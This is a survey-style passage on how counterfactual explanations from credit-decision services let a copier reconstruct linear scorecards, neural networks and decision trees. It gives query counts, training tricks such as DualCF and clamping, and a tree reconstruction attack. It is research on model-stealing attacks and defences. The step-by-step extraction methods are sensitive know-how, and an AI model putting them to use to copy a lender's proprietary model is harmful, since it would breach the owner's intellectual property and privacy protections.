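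The theorem shows only that $d+1$ queries are enough, although the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes that many as required. As in the toy example, $d$ queries are enough if the copier keeps the first answer and then varies the first applicant in directions other than the one the service recommends. A raw-input model with HELOC's 23 inputs therefore takes 23 queries to copy under L1 distance, compared with one under Euclidean distance. Copying the model from exact probabilities takes about as many queries as under L1, because each L1 counterfactual, like each probability, gives one equation.

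### Working from other people's refusals

All of this assumes that the copier can choose the inputs. Someone who has merely collected other people's decisions can't, but Otto and colleagues show that those decisions settle many others. Suppose the lender approved (8, 1) and refused (4, 3). It must also refuse (2, 4), because (4, 3) lies on the line between (8, 1) and (2, 4), and a linear model that approves both ends of a line approves everything in between. In general, a refusal is certain for any input that can be written as

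$$x=\sum_{i\in R}u_i x_i-\sum_{j\in A}u_j x_j,\qquad \sum_{i\in R}u_i-\sum_{j\in A}u_j=1,\qquad u\ge 0,$$

where $R$ and $A$ are the refused and approved inputs seen so far. Here (2, 4) is 1.5 × (4, 3) − 0.5 × (8, 1). Standard linear-programming software can check whether suitable numbers $u$ exist, without recovering any of the model's weights. Swapping $R$ and $A$ gives the test for a certain approval.

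Counterfactuals let the copier deduce the lender's decision for more inputs. Each one lies on the boundary, and every input closer to the applicant than the counterfactual must get the same decision as the applicant. From the single L1 counterfactual (4, 1.75), the copier can deduce that the lender refuses (5, 3) and approves (3.5, 1), but the decision on (6, 2) remains unknown. With a single Euclidean counterfactual, the copier can deduce the decision for every input.

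### Counterfactuals that overshoot

An applicant who follows advice that leads exactly to the boundary could lose the loan by falling slightly short. A robust counterfactual allows for this by giving the closest point at which the lender would still approve after any further change of size up to a fixed $\rho$. With $\rho=0.5$ and Euclidean distance, the service returns (4.9, 1.8) for an applicant at (4, 3). A copier who knows $\rho$ gets the weights from the direction of the change as before, then moves half a unit back toward (4, 3) to find the boundary at (4.6, 2.2).

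Otto and colleagues' counts for the four cases are:

| Type of counterfactual | Differentiable distance (e.g. Euclidean) | Non-differentiable distance (e.g. L1) |
|---|---|---|
| Closest | 1 | $d+1$ |
| Robust, with $\rho$ known | 1, plus 1 ordinary query | $d+1$, plus $d+1$ ordinary queries |

They conclude that robust counterfactuals add a layer of privacy. In lending, this layer provides very little protection, because the ordinary queries reveal only whether the lender approves the original applicant, and anyone who receives a counterfactual with a refusal already knows that.

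Not knowing $\rho$ is more of a nuisance, because the copier then has the slope of the boundary but not its position. Wang and colleagues prove a lemma that gets around this. They developed DualCF mainly for training surrogates of neural networks, but for a linear model it needs no training. The copier submits the counterfactual $c$ as a new query and receives its own counterfactual, $c'$. If the service overshoots by the same amount in both directions, then

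$$c=x_0+aw,\qquad c'=x_0-aw,\qquad \frac{c+c'}{2}=x_0,$$

where $x_0$ is on the boundary and $a$ depends on the overshoot. In the toy example, the service answers (4.9, 1.8) with (4.3, 2.6), and the midpoint is (4.6, 2.2). Two queries therefore recover the rule, whatever the margin.

The margins need not be equal. Suppose the service looks for a 95% probability of whichever outcome it is switching to, but the lender approves only applicants with at least a 90% probability of repayment. The two counterfactuals then have repayment probabilities of 95% and 5%, and their midpoint has a probability of 50%, well below the approval threshold. A more basic problem is that $c$ is an approved applicant, and lenders usually have no reason to explain approvals. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that explaining how to turn a desired decision into an undesired one is uncommon. If the service gives counterfactuals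 only to refused applicants, the copier can instead run a binary search between the refused applicant and $c$, which takes roughly ten yes-or-no queries.

### Unknown scaling, limits and fixed features

Oksuz and colleagues list Otto and colleagues' result as exact recovery "under exact-oracle assumptions". The theorems also assume that every input can be any real number and that the service may change all the inputs. Credit data violate most of these conditions, but for several of the violations the copier needs only a few more queries.

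One is that the copier may not know how the service scales its inputs. Income in dollars and the number of credit cards are not comparable, so a service will normally rescale its inputs before measuring distance. Wang and colleagues' experiments used Euclidean distance on normalised features. Suppose the toy service divides each change by the input's standard deviation, which is 2 for income and 1 for debt. A unit change in income now adds less to the distance than a unit change in debt, and the answer to (4, 3) becomes about (5.15, 2.62). A copier unaware of the rescaling would conclude that one unit of income offsets three units of debt, when it really offsets 0.75. The copier can avoid this error by ignoring the direction of the change and collecting points on the boundary, as with L1. The service answers (2, 3) with about (4.54, 2.15), and the line through the two answers has the correct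 slope. So the copier needs $d$ queries instead of one, or fewer if auxiliary data give a good estimate of the scaling.

*Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (Ustun, Spangher and Liu, 2018) proposes measuring changes by population percentile, so that moving from the 90th to the 95th percentile of income can count as harder than moving from the 50th to the 55th. No fixed rescaling can undo this measure. The direction of the easiest change therefore varies from one applicant to another, but points on the boundary remain just as useful.

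Limits on the inputs can also distort the direction. For the applicant at (1, 0.5), the closest point on the toy boundary would have a debt of −0.14. If debt can't go below zero, the service returns about (1.67, 0) instead, and a copier would wrongly infer weights in the ratio 4 to −3. A copier who sees debt stop at exactly zero should suspect this and try another applicant.

A copier can recover the weights on fixed features, which counterfactuals never change, by making one extra query for each. In an experiment on Give Me Some Credit, Ustun and colleagues let the service change everything except age and number of dependents. The counterfactuals don't directly reveal the weights on those two features, but a copier can submit a second application with a different age, even though a real applicant can't change theirs. In the toy example, suppose debt is fixed. The applicant at (4, 3) then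 needs an income of 5.67, while one at (4, 2) needs 4.33. One unit of debt therefore requires 1.33 units of income, which is the correct ratio. A linear model with continuous inputs and two fixed features would take three queries under Euclidean distance. Ustun and colleagues also prove that if inputs are bounded and at least one is fixed, some refused applicants may have no counterfactual. A query for such an applicant yields a refusal but no boundary point, so the copier has to make another.

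A service may also give several counterfactuals at once, which helps the copier. Ustun and colleagues' software produces lists in which each option changes a different set of features. They trained a logistic regression on the Taiwanese credit-card data and show the list for one refused person. The person could raise their most recent payment from \$0 to \$790. With one more month of zero balance, \$515 would be enough, and with one fewer month of low spending, \$775 would. The first change therefore lowers the required payment by \$275 and the second by \$15. Together they should lower it to \$500, which is the amount in the list. So a single explanation gives the relative weights of three features, apart from any rounding. Ustun and colleagues recognised that lenders might worry about model theft and suggested calculating a lower bound on how many counterfactuals a copier would need. Otto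 and colleagues' counts are upper bounds, so a lender can use them to see how few counterfactuals are enough to copy a model, but not how many it can safely give.

### Counterfactuals that are only roughly the closest

Many services search for counterfactuals with heuristics and return a point that is close but not the closest. This undermines the one-query result, because any error in the counterfactual causes an error in the recovered weights. In *Learning Half-Spaces from Perturbed Contrastive Examples*, Alavi Razavi Ravari, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) analyse the case in which the error shrinks as the query gets closer to the boundary. The copier submits each counterfactual as the next query.

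Suppose the error is at most a quarter of the squared distance to the boundary. For an applicant one unit away, the counterfactual is within 0.25 of the ideal point, and the direction of the change can be wrong by up to 14 degrees. That counterfactual becomes the second query. It is at most 0.25 from the boundary, so the second query's error is at most 0.016, and the third's is at most 0.00006. By then the direction is correct to within about a quarter of a degree. For errors of this kind, the number of queries grows no faster than $\log\log(1/\varepsilon)+\log d$, where $\varepsilon$ is the share of inputs that the surrogate may get wrong. Going from 1% to 0.01% errors doubles $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, which adds only a constant to the number of queries.

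With decisions alone, the copier needs at least on the order of $(1/\varepsilon)^{(d-1)/(d+1)}$ queries in the worst case, which is nearly $1/\varepsilon$ when the model has many inputs. The number is this high largely because some models approve only a small corner of the input space, which the copier must first find. Even a poor counterfactual gives the copier an approved input. The copier can then use Lowd and Meek's method, or search between the applicant and the counterfactual for points on the boundary. This works even when a service's errors don't shrink near the boundary, or when a lender doesn't explain approvals and the copier therefore can't submit one counterfactual to get the next. In both of these common situations, the copier loses most of the reduction in queries but can still recover a linear model with continuous inputs to any desired precision.

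### Whole numbers, bands and yes-or-no answers

Discrete inputs are a bigger problem because the closest approved point may not be on the boundary. If income and debt must be whole numbers, the closest approved point to (4, 3) is (5, 2), which is off the boundary, and the change of (1, −1) wrongly suggests that the two weights are equal in size. The copier learns only that the lender approves (5, 2) and refuses every whole-number point closer to (4, 3), which narrows the range of possible weights without determining them. The method can still work if one input is continuous and has enough influence on the decision. The copier finds that input's cut-off by binary search, changes one discrete input, and measures how far the cut-off moves.

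A conventional banded scorecard has no such input. A counterfactual moves the applicant to another band, so the copier again gets inequalities instead of equations. The one-query theorem therefore applies to logistic regressions on raw inputs but not to the most traditional kind of credit-scoring model. SHAP values for the log-odds do not have this limitation.

When every input is a yes-or-no answer, the number of queries needed depends heavily on the rule. *Formal Models of Active Learning from Contrastive Examples* (Mansouri, Simon and colleagues, 2025) measures distance by the number of answers that change. Suppose a form has twenty questions and the lender approves anyone who has a job, a bank account and a guarantor. A copier who answers "no" to everything receives a counterfactual with those three answers changed, which reveals the whole rule in one query. If the rule can also require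 some answers to be "no", two queries are enough.

But Mansouri and colleagues also prove that some simple rules on $m$ yes-or-no inputs take at least $2^{m-2}-1$ queries to recover, or 262,143 for twenty inputs. Suppose the lender approves everyone with a guarantor, refuses everyone else who has been bankrupt, and approves the remaining applicants only if their other eighteen answers match one particular combination. A linear scorecard can express this rule with a very large weight for the guarantor, a smaller negative one for bankruptcy, and equal-sized weights for the rest. Whenever the lender refuses someone, the service can truthfully reply that a guarantor would have changed the decision, so the copier has to try the combinations one by one. This makes exact recovery impractical but hardly affects fidelity, because a surrogate that approves people with a guarantor and refuses everyone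 else would be wrong about just one of the 1,048,576 possible applications.

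## How much do counterfactuals speed up copying a neural-network credit model?

One counterfactual can be enough to recover a linear scorecard, but a neural network's decision boundary bends, so each counterfactual gives information only about the part of the boundary near it. The copier therefore has to collect many counterfactuals and train a surrogate on them. In the clearest comparison on credit data, a copier reached 80% fidelity with 50 queries when the service returned counterfactuals, and needed more than 1,000 when it did not. That copier started with no applicant data, and there is weaker evidence that counterfactuals speed up copying for copiers that start with more information. Most research since 2020 has been about how to train on counterfactuals without misplacing the boundary.

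### Counterfactuals as extra training examples

Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020) published the first attack of this kind in *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*. The copier submits applicants and records the decision and the counterfactual for each. The surrogate is then trained on the applicants, labelled with the decisions they received, and on the counterfactuals, labelled with the opposite decisions. Each query therefore yields one approved example and one refused example. This balance helps when the lender approves nearly everyone, because the applicants alone would provide very few refusals.

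The researchers attacked small neural networks trained on three public data sets. Adult contains US census records from 1994 and is used to predict who earns more than \$50,000. COMPAS contains records of offenders in Florida and is used to predict who will reoffend. The third is the Taiwanese credit-card data. The service explained both favourable and unfavourable decisions using a program called DiCE, which can return several counterfactuals for one input.

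The attack worked better when the copier knew more about the data. On Adult, a copier with real records to submit built a surrogate with 94 to 95% fidelity after 1,000 queries. A copier who knew only the distribution of each input, and so combined realistic ages and jobs at random, reached about 93%. One who drew every input at random reached 84 to 86%. A copier who tried several other architectures and kept the best did about as well as one who knew the target's architecture. On the Taiwanese data, where the copier had real records, fidelity was 97% after 100 queries and about 98% after 1,000.

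Aïvodji and colleagues compare these results with surrogates trained on predictions alone, which did much worse. The cause is more likely a training problem than a shortage of queries, so we can't tell from the comparison how many queries the counterfactuals saved. On Adult, 8,059 queries without counterfactuals gave a fidelity of 81%, less than the random-input copier achieved with an eighth as many. That surrogate predicted people's true incomes with 76% accuracy, which is what it would have scored by putting everyone in the lower income group. On the Taiwanese data, accuracy without counterfactuals was 77.9%, the same as the share of cardholders who did not default. These surrogates seem to have learned almost nothing from thousands of labelled examples. On COMPAS, fidelity without counterfactuals rose from 71% to 85% when the researchers changed only the architecture.

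The fidelity figures are still informative when compared with a surrogate that always gives the more common answer. On the Taiwanese data, that surrogate would score about 88.5%, assuming the failed baseline did the same, so 98% is a large improvement. On Adult, it would score 81%, so the 84 to 86% from random inputs is only a small improvement.

### Why the surrogate misplaces the boundary

Adding counterfactuals as ordinary examples introduces an error that Wang and colleagues named decision boundary shift. The toy scorecard can illustrate how it arises. When debt is fixed at 4 and only income varies, the lender approves incomes of 7 and above.

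A copier submits incomes of 1 and 3. The lender refuses both and returns a counterfactual of 7 for each, an income it would approve. A surrogate trained on these examples can fit them perfectly with any cut-off between 3 and 7. Training tends to leave a margin on both sides, so the surrogate's cut-off ends up near 5, halfway between the nearest refusal and approval. The surrogate then approves applicants with incomes between 5 and 7, whom the lender would refuse. If incomes are spread evenly from 0 to 10, that is 20% of all applicants.

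The size of the error depends on which applicants the copier submitted. Incomes of 0 and 1 would have put the cut-off near 4 and raised the error to 30%, while one more refused applicant at 6 would have moved it to 6.5 and cut the error to 5%. The copier can reduce the shift by sending more queries until some fall close to the boundary, but the extra queries cancel out the reduction that counterfactuals were supposed to bring.

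If the model had a single input, one approved applicant would solve the problem. Someone with an income of 9 would get a counterfactual just below 7, which locates the cut-off from the other side. With ten inputs, an approved applicant's counterfactual will usually lie on a different part of the boundary from those of refused applicants, and the surrogate can still be wrong between those points.

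Wang and colleagues argue that, with neural networks, the service can hardly reduce the shift by returning counterfactuals with a higher probability of approval. Training pushes the network towards near-certain probabilities for all its examples, so the probability rises steeply at the boundary, and a point with a 90% chance of approval is still close to it. Requiring a higher probability therefore barely evens out how far the counterfactuals and the queries lie from the boundary.

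### Pairing a counterfactual with its own counterfactual

DualCF, the method of Wang and colleagues, replaces the distant queries with close ones. As in their method for linear models, the copier submits the counterfactual $c$ of an applicant $x$ as a new query and receives its counterfactual $c'$. The points $c$ and $c'$ lie just on either side of the boundary. The copier discards $x$, repeats this for other applicants, and trains the surrogate on the pairs of $c$ and $c'$. In the one-input example, the service might return 7.1 for 3 and then 6.9 for 7.1, which puts the surrogate's cut-off at 7.

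Both members of a pair must also go into the same training batch, the small group of examples used for each update of the surrogate's weights. Fidelity fell when the researchers shuffled them into different batches. A variant called DualCFX, which keeps the original applicant $x$ as a third example, did slightly better, and Wang and colleagues recommend it as the default.

The researchers tested both versions on Give Me Some Credit, HELOC, two synthetic data sets, and one on house prices. For Give Me Some Credit, they kept all 10,026 people with a bad outcome and an equal number with a good one, so a surrogate that approved everyone would be right about half the time. For HELOC, they kept the ten most important inputs. Half of each data set trained the target, a quarter supplied the copier's queries, and the last quarter measured fidelity. The surrogate had the same architecture as the target,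 with hidden layers of 20 and 10 units, and the researchers averaged the results over 100 runs.

On both credit data sets, DualCF and DualCFX had the highest average fidelity when the copier had few queries. Their results also generally varied less from run to run than those of Aïvodji and colleagues' method or of training on predictions alone. The differences shrank as the number of queries grew, because enough predictions will train a good surrogate without explanations. The algorithm counts only the starting applicants as queries, but each one takes two requests, so the reduction in requests is smaller than this count suggests.

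With few queries, counterfactuals found using Euclidean distance gave better surrogates on the real data than those found using L1 distance, perhaps because an L1 counterfactual changes only a few inputs. L1 counterfactuals also reveal less about linear models.

DualCF always needs the lender to explain an approval, which is the same obstacle as in the linear case. Wang and colleagues suggested that services could protect themselves by giving counterfactuals in only one direction.

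### Copying from refusals alone

Dissanayake and Dutta (2024), in *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations*, showed that one-sided counterfactuals are often enough. Their method, counterfactual clamping, changes the loss function, which is the penalty that training tries to reduce. Ordinary applicants keep the usual penalty for a wrong or unconfident prediction. If $q$ is the surrogate's approval probability for a counterfactual, the penalty for that counterfactual is

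$$\ell(q)=\begin{cases}-\tfrac12\ln q-\tfrac12\ln(1-q)-\ln 2 & \text{if } q\le \tfrac12,\\[2pt] 0 & \text{if } q>\tfrac12.\end{cases}$$

A surrogate that gives the counterfactual an approval probability of 30% gets a penalty of 0.09, and at 50% or above the penalty is zero. If the copier had labelled the counterfactual as an ordinary approval, the penalty would still be 0.69 at 50% and 0.11 at 90%. Training would then keep raising the probability by moving the boundary away from the counterfactual and into the region of refused applicants.

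In the one-input example, the refusals at 1 and 3 push the surrogate's cut-off upwards, and the counterfactuals push back only when it reaches 7, so it settles close to the right place. If the copier has also submitted an approved applicant at 9, the cut-off settles near 6, midway between 3 and 9, because the surrogate already approves the counterfactual at 7, which therefore adds no penalty. The error is still only half as large as with ordinary labels, which would again put the cut-off at 5.

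Training the surrogate to give every counterfactual a probability of exactly 50% is simpler than clamping, but Dissanayake and Dutta found that it gave worse results. Many services return counterfactuals that lie well inside the approved region, and forcing the boundary through those points moves it too far into that region.

The researchers tested clamping against Aïvodji and colleagues' method, giving both methods counterfactuals for refused applicants only. With 400 queries and a surrogate of the same architecture as the target, clamping raised average fidelity, the share of test applicants on whom the surrogate agreed with the target, from 91% to 96% on HELOC and from 89% to 99% on the Taiwanese data. A surrogate with an extra hidden layer did nearly as well, reaching 95% and 97%. The researchers had balanced the Taiwanese data, and HELOC is nearly balanced already, so a surrogate could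 not reach these figures by always giving the more common answer.

The improvement was smaller on inputs drawn evenly from the whole input space, where fidelity rose from 92% to 94% on HELOC and from 95% to 96% on the Taiwanese data. In another HELOC test, with only 100 queries, clamping raised fidelity on real applicants from 90% to 94% but left it at 92% on random inputs. With 200 queries on HELOC, clamping reached 95% or 96% fidelity with most types of counterfactual, including sparse ones and ones that left certain inputs fixed. It reached only 82% with C-CHVAE, which uses a second neural network to generate realistic-looking applicants.

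These gains measure how much better clamping uses the counterfactuals than the older method does. They are not the marginal leakage, since both surrogates had counterfactuals to learn from. A separate comparison shows how much the copier loses when the lender explains only refusals:

| Training method | Who gets counterfactuals | HELOC, 100 queries | HELOC, 200 queries | Taiwanese data, 100 queries | Taiwanese data, 200 queries |
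|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary labels (Aïvodji and colleagues) | refused and approved | 94% | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| DualCFX (Wang and colleagues) | refused and approved | 97% | 98% | 99% | 99% |
| Clamping (Dissanayake and Dutta) | refused only | 90% | 92% | 94% | 98% |
| Clamping (Dissanayake and Dutta) | refused and approved | 98% | 98% | 99% | 99% |

The query counts again refer to starting applicants, and the one-sided surrogate had the fewest training examples. On HELOC, it did worse than the oldest method did when every applicant got an explanation. A lender that explains only its refusals therefore reveals less about its model, although a copier can still reach 90% or more.

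All the surrogates in the table had the same architecture as the target. When Dissanayake and Dutta gave the surrogate an extra layer, DualCFX fell to 91 or 92% on HELOC, below the 92 to 95% from ordinary labels. Clamping with counterfactuals for everyone still reached 96 or 97%. Wang and colleagues had found that adding a layer made little difference to DualCFX, so it is unclear how well the method works when the copier has to guess the architecture.

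### How many tangent planes make a curved boundary?

Dissanayake and Dutta also analysed how quickly the error could fall if the counterfactuals were exact. They prove that the line from an applicant to the closest counterfactual under Euclidean distance meets any smooth boundary at a right angle. Each counterfactual therefore gives the copier a point on the boundary and the tangent plane there. The copier can build a surrogate directly from these planes, without training.

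Suppose a lender has two inputs and approves everyone inside a circle of radius 1, which has an area of 3.14. Four evenly spaced counterfactuals give tangent lines that form a square of area 4 around the circle. A surrogate that approves everyone in the square never wrongly refuses anyone, but it wrongly approves applicants in the corners, which have a total area of 0.86. Eight counterfactuals give an octagon and reduce this area to 0.17, and sixteen reduce it to 0.04. Doubling the number of queries cuts the error to about a quarter.

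More inputs make the improvement much slower. With $n$ queries and $d$ inputs, the expected share of inputs on which surrogate and target disagree shrinks in proportion to

$$n^{-2/(d-1)}.$$

For two inputs the exponent is −2, as with the circle. For ten inputs it is −2/9, so halving the error takes about 23 times as many queries ($2^{9/2}$). With all 23 of HELOC's inputs, it would take 2,048 times as many.

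The theorem assumes that the approved region is convex, meaning that every point on a straight line between two approved applicants is also approved, and that the region's boundary has a continuous second derivative. It also assumes that each counterfactual is the closest point under Euclidean distance, that the copier draws queries independently from one distribution, and that the test inputs are spread evenly over the whole input space. The rate holds only as the number of queries becomes very large. Dissanayake and Dutta acknowledge that few models have convex boundaries, and add that a copier needs a denser set of queries if the refused region is the convex one.

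The calculation probably overstates how hard it is to copy a real credit model. In the experiments with clamping on the Adult and HELOC datasets, the error fell faster than the theorem predicts. Real applicants also occupy only a small part of the input space, so a surrogate can be inaccurate across most of the rest without losing much fidelity on those applicants.

Networks with ReLU units need a different analysis because their boundaries consist of flat pieces joined at edges. Dissanayake and Dutta divide the input space into small cells and assume that the boundary is flat within each cell it crosses. One exact counterfactual in each of these cells then reveals the whole boundary. If the boundary crosses $k$ cells, and a random query has at least a probability $v$ of producing a counterfactual in any given one of them, then $n$ queries succeed with a probability of at least

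$$1-k(1-v)^n.$$

For example, with 100 cells and $v$ equal to 1%, about 760 queries give a 95% chance of success. If some part of the boundary is the closest for only 0.1% of inputs, the number rises to about 7,600. A boundary with many folds is hard to copy because it crosses more cells and some of them are rarely the closest.

The same reasoning shows why one-sided counterfactuals slow the copier down. A linear model has only one flat piece, so the copier can recover it from a single exact counterfactual. But the copier gets a counterfactual only if the lender refuses the query. The toy scorecard refuses 74% of random inputs, so, ignoring complications at the edges of the input range, the copier has a 74% chance of success with one random query and a 93% chance with two. If the lender explained approvals as well, the first query would always succeed.

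### Later tests on credit data

*Classifier Reconstruction Through Counterfactual-Aware Wasserstein Prototypes* (Zhao, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports higher fidelity than clamping when the copier has few queries. Its surrogate uses a prototype for each decision rather than a neural network. Each prototype is a kind of average of the applicants who received that decision, shifted towards the counterfactuals. A new applicant gets the decision of the nearer prototype. With 300 to 500 queries, the reported fidelity is 93 to 95% on HELOC, compared with 89 to 93% for clamping, and 93 to 97% on the Taiwanese data, compared with 87 to 91%.

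This comparison deserves little weight. The targets were logistic regressions, which a copier can recover from one exact Euclidean counterfactual without training anything. The numbers for the older methods are also strange. On all four data sets, the averages and standard deviations for Aïvodji and colleagues' method at 500 queries are identical to those Dissanayake and Dutta had published for 400 queries against neural networks. For every 100 fewer queries, each average for the two older methods falls by exactly 2 points and each standard deviation rises by exactly 0.3. Separate experiments would be very unlikely to produce this pattern. Zhao and colleagues also report 89% for clamping at 400 queries on the Taiwanese data, ten points below the original result.

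In *Knowledge Distillation-Based Model Extraction Attack using GAN-based Private Counterfactual Explanations*, Ezzeddine, Ayoub and Giordano (2024) trained the same surrogate with and without counterfactuals, which makes theirs a more useful test. Their targets were networks with 16 hidden layers, trained on card-fraud records, Californian house prices and the Give Me Some Credit dataset. The copier knew nothing about the data or the architecture and submitted up to 1,000 random inputs.

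On Give Me Some Credit, fidelity was 55 to 75% without counterfactuals and 80 to 85% with them. Fifty queries with counterfactuals matched the fidelity of more than 1,000 without, a reduction of over twentyfold. On the card-fraud data, 50 queries with counterfactuals reached 83% fidelity, which also took over 1,000 without them. On the house-price data, counterfactuals raised fidelity by only about 10 points.

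The researchers then improved the attack with knowledge distillation, in which the surrogate learns to reproduce the target's probabilities as well as its decisions. This raised fidelity by a further 2 to 6 points when the copier had counterfactuals. On Give Me Some Credit, distillation with counterfactuals reached 82% fidelity with 50 queries and 85% with 100, while ordinary training on the counterfactuals needed 300 and 500 queries to reach the same levels. Distillation requires the service to return probabilities, but Dissanayake and Dutta's method does not.

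The twentyfold saving may not apply to a rival lender. In the random inputs, each feature took a value between −3 and 3 independently of the others, so few inputs resembled real people. The service's counterfactuals came from a network trained to imitate the lender's own data, so they gave the copier more realistic applicants to train on as well as information about the boundary. A rival with its own records would already have realistic applicants. The absolute figures may also mislead, because a surrogate that approved everyone would score above 85% if the researchers did not rebalance the Give Me Some Credit dataset.

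The same group later repeated the attack on other data (Ezzeddine, Akel and colleagues, 2025, *On the interplay of Explainability, Privacy and Predictive Performance*). With ordinary counterfactuals and 1,000 queries, fidelity reached 80% for house prices and 96% for brain recordings that show whether a person's eyes are open. Both tests used the same method, surrogate and number of queries, so the result for one data set is a poor guide to how easily someone could copy a model trained on another. Oksuz and colleagues likewise decline to rank extraction attacks across papers, where the baselines, auxiliary data and choice of queries also differ.

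## Can a tree-based credit model be recovered exactly?

A tree-based credit model can be recovered exactly if the service answers a particular kind of counterfactual query and the trees don't divide applicants too finely. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2025) gives a method that recovers every decision of a tree or forest and proves that the copy is complete. On one small public data set, the method copied forests with thousands of nodes in at most about 150 queries. However, lenders have little reason to answer such queries, and the experiments did not include boosted trees, which are common in lending.

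### Why trees need a different method

The fastest attacks on scorecards and neural networks use gradients, but a tree's gradient is zero almost everywhere. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) proves that after learning a tree's gradient at one applicant, practically every pattern of decisions remains possible for any finite set of other applicants.

Counterfactuals also help recover tree-based models, but they reveal thresholds rather than weights. A tree or forest divides the input space into boxes and gives every point in a box the same decision. Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2026) point out in *Counterfactual Maps* that the closest counterfactual is the nearest point of the nearest box with another decision. Only the features outside that box's range have to change, and each moves just to the box's edge, so every changed feature reveals a threshold. One Euclidean counterfactual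 gives all the weights of a linear model, but a tree's counterfactual typically gives only one or a few thresholds and no information about distant ones.

### Uncovering a small tree

Suppose a lender again uses income and debt, each on a scale from 0 to 10, but decides with a tree. If debt is 4 or less, the lender approves anyone with an income of at least 2. If debt is above 4, the applicant needs an income of at least 9.

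In the Tree Reconstruction Attack of Khouna and colleagues, each query consists of a point and a box. The service gives the decision for the point and the closest counterfactual inside the box, or replies that the box contains none. The copier starts with a box that covers all possible inputs and always submits the centre:

| Query | Income range | Debt range | Centre | Decision | Counterfactual in the box |
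|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–10 | 0–10 | (5, 5) | refused | (5, 4) |
| 2 | 0–10 | 0–4 | (5, 2) | approved | (just under 2, 2) |
| 3 | 0–10 | 4–10 | (5, 7) | refused | (9, 7) |
| 4 | 0–2 | 0–4 | (1, 2) | refused | none |
| 5 | 2–10 | 0–4 | (6, 2) | approved | none |
| 6 | 0–9 | 4–10 | (4.5, 7) | refused | none |
| 7 | 9–10 | 4–10 | (9.5, 7) | approved | none |

The first counterfactual lowers debt to 4, so the copier cuts the box there and searches each part separately. If a counterfactual changes several inputs, the copier cuts at each new value. When a box contains no counterfactual, every input in it gets the same decision as the centre, so the copier labels the box with that decision. The attack stops when no unlabelled boxes remain. The labelled boxes cover every possible input, so the surrogate is functionally equivalent to the target, although its tests may come in a different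 order.

Confining the search to a box prevents the service from revealing the same threshold again. Without that limit, the closest counterfactual would have been a debt just above 4 for query 2 and a debt of 4 for query 3, both of which point to a threshold the copier already knew.

The copier can also stop early. After each cut, the surrogate provisionally assigns the centre's decision to one part and the opposite decision to the other. After query 1, it approves everyone with a debt of 4 or less and refuses everyone else, which is correct for 86% of the square. After query 3, it is correct everywhere, and the copier needs the last four queries only to prove this.

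### Comparing the attack with an all-knowing copier

Otto and colleagues note that for many types of model, nobody has worked out how many queries a complete extraction takes. Khouna and colleagues approach this question with competitive analysis, which compares the attack with a copier who already has the tree and only needs to confirm it. For the toy tree, that copier could send only four queries, numbers 4 to 7. The real attack took seven, or 1.75 times as many.

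The ratio gets worse when the attack finds the thresholds in an unhelpful order. Suppose a lender refuses everyone with a debt above 6, approves the rest if their income is at least 5.5, and sends the others to a loan officer. The centre, (5, 5), goes to the loan officer, and the closest different outcome is at an income of 5.5. The copier splits the space there, but the debt threshold runs through both parts, so the copier has to find it twice. The attack takes seven queries and ends with four boxes, while a copier that already knew the model could confirm the three outcomes with three queries.

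If input $i$ has $s_i$ thresholds, and there are $n$ thresholds in total, the worst possible ratio is

$$\frac{2\prod_{i=1}^{d}(s_i+1)-1}{n+1}.$$

This version comes from the conference slides of Khouna and colleagues. In an earlier text, the divisor was $2n+1$, on the assumption that the all-knowing copier also needs a query for each threshold. With ten inputs and two thresholds on each, the attack could take 118,097 queries to recover a tree that an all-knowing copier could confirm in 21. Khouna and colleagues prove that no attack that repeatedly cuts boxes at the counterfactuals can guarantee a better ratio, wherever in the box it places its queries. This limit applies to the worst-case tree, and the trees in their experiments were much easier to copy.

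### Results for single trees and forests

The experiments used five public data sets: German Credit, the Taiwanese credit-card data, Adult, COMPAS and a set of student grades. The researchers trained decision trees of various depths on each data set, and random forests (ensembles whose trees vote on the outcome) on COMPAS only. OCEAN, the program from *Optimal Counterfactual Explanations in Tree Ensembles* (Parmentier and Vidal, 2021), computed the exact closest counterfactuals.

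For single trees, the main competing method was PathFinding, which Tramèr and colleagues used to extract a German Credit tree from predictions alone. Khouna and colleagues usually needed orders of magnitude fewer queries, including on the two credit data sets. The advantage was smaller for large trees on Adult and the student data, which have the most inputs (over 40 each after the researchers converted categories into yes-or-no inputs).

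Much of the saving probably comes from counterfactuals giving thresholds directly, whereas PathFinding has to find them by binary search. At the precision used here (0.00001 on inputs scaled from 0 to 1), each search takes about 17 queries. *BarkBeetle* (2025) describes an alternative that uses active learning to choose its queries and, unlike PathFinding, doesn't need to identify the leaf each query reaches. It takes more queries but works better on trees where several paths lead to the same answer.

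The other baselines were the surrogate-training methods of Aïvodji and colleagues and of Wang and colleagues. The Tree Reconstruction Attack had higher average fidelity than these methods on single trees at every query budget. The surrogates did better when they were trees rather than neural networks, but it didn't help the attacker to know the target's exact settings. They also tended to do better with DiCE's approximate counterfactuals than with exact ones, perhaps because the approximate ones were more varied. Exact counterfactuals help mainly if the attack uses the fact that no closer counterfactual exists.

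On the COMPAS forests, the attack took between 74 and 148 queries on average and recovered every decision. A forest of 50 trees, with about 9,150 nodes, took 148. Across all the forests, queries grew roughly as the number of nodes to the power 0.38, so doubling the nodes added only about 30%. Khouna and colleagues attribute this slow growth to redundancy, since many trees in a large forest repeat each other's tests. The data set must also have helped, because COMPAS has only five inputs, three of them yes-or-no, so even a huge forest can't divide it very finely. The forest experiments didn't use either credit data set.

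The surrogates did nearly as well on these forests with 3,000 queries. Their fidelity on real records was 98 or 99% with Wang and colleagues' method and DiCE counterfactuals, and rounded to 100% in the other combinations. The researchers chose 3,000 in advance, and the surrogates may have needed fewer. The saving in queries is therefore at most twentyfold. The surrogates still come with no proof that they are complete.

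### Why a test set can miss a branch

Suppose one real applicant in 200 falls into the toy tree's smallest box, with an income of at least 9 and a debt above 4. A test set of 200 people, the size used for German Credit, has a 37% chance of including nobody from that box. A surrogate that wrongly refuses everyone in the box could then still score 100%. If one such person does appear, the error lowers the score by only half a percentage point. This hardly matters to a rival lender, but someone looking for unusual applications that the lender would approve might want exactly that branch.

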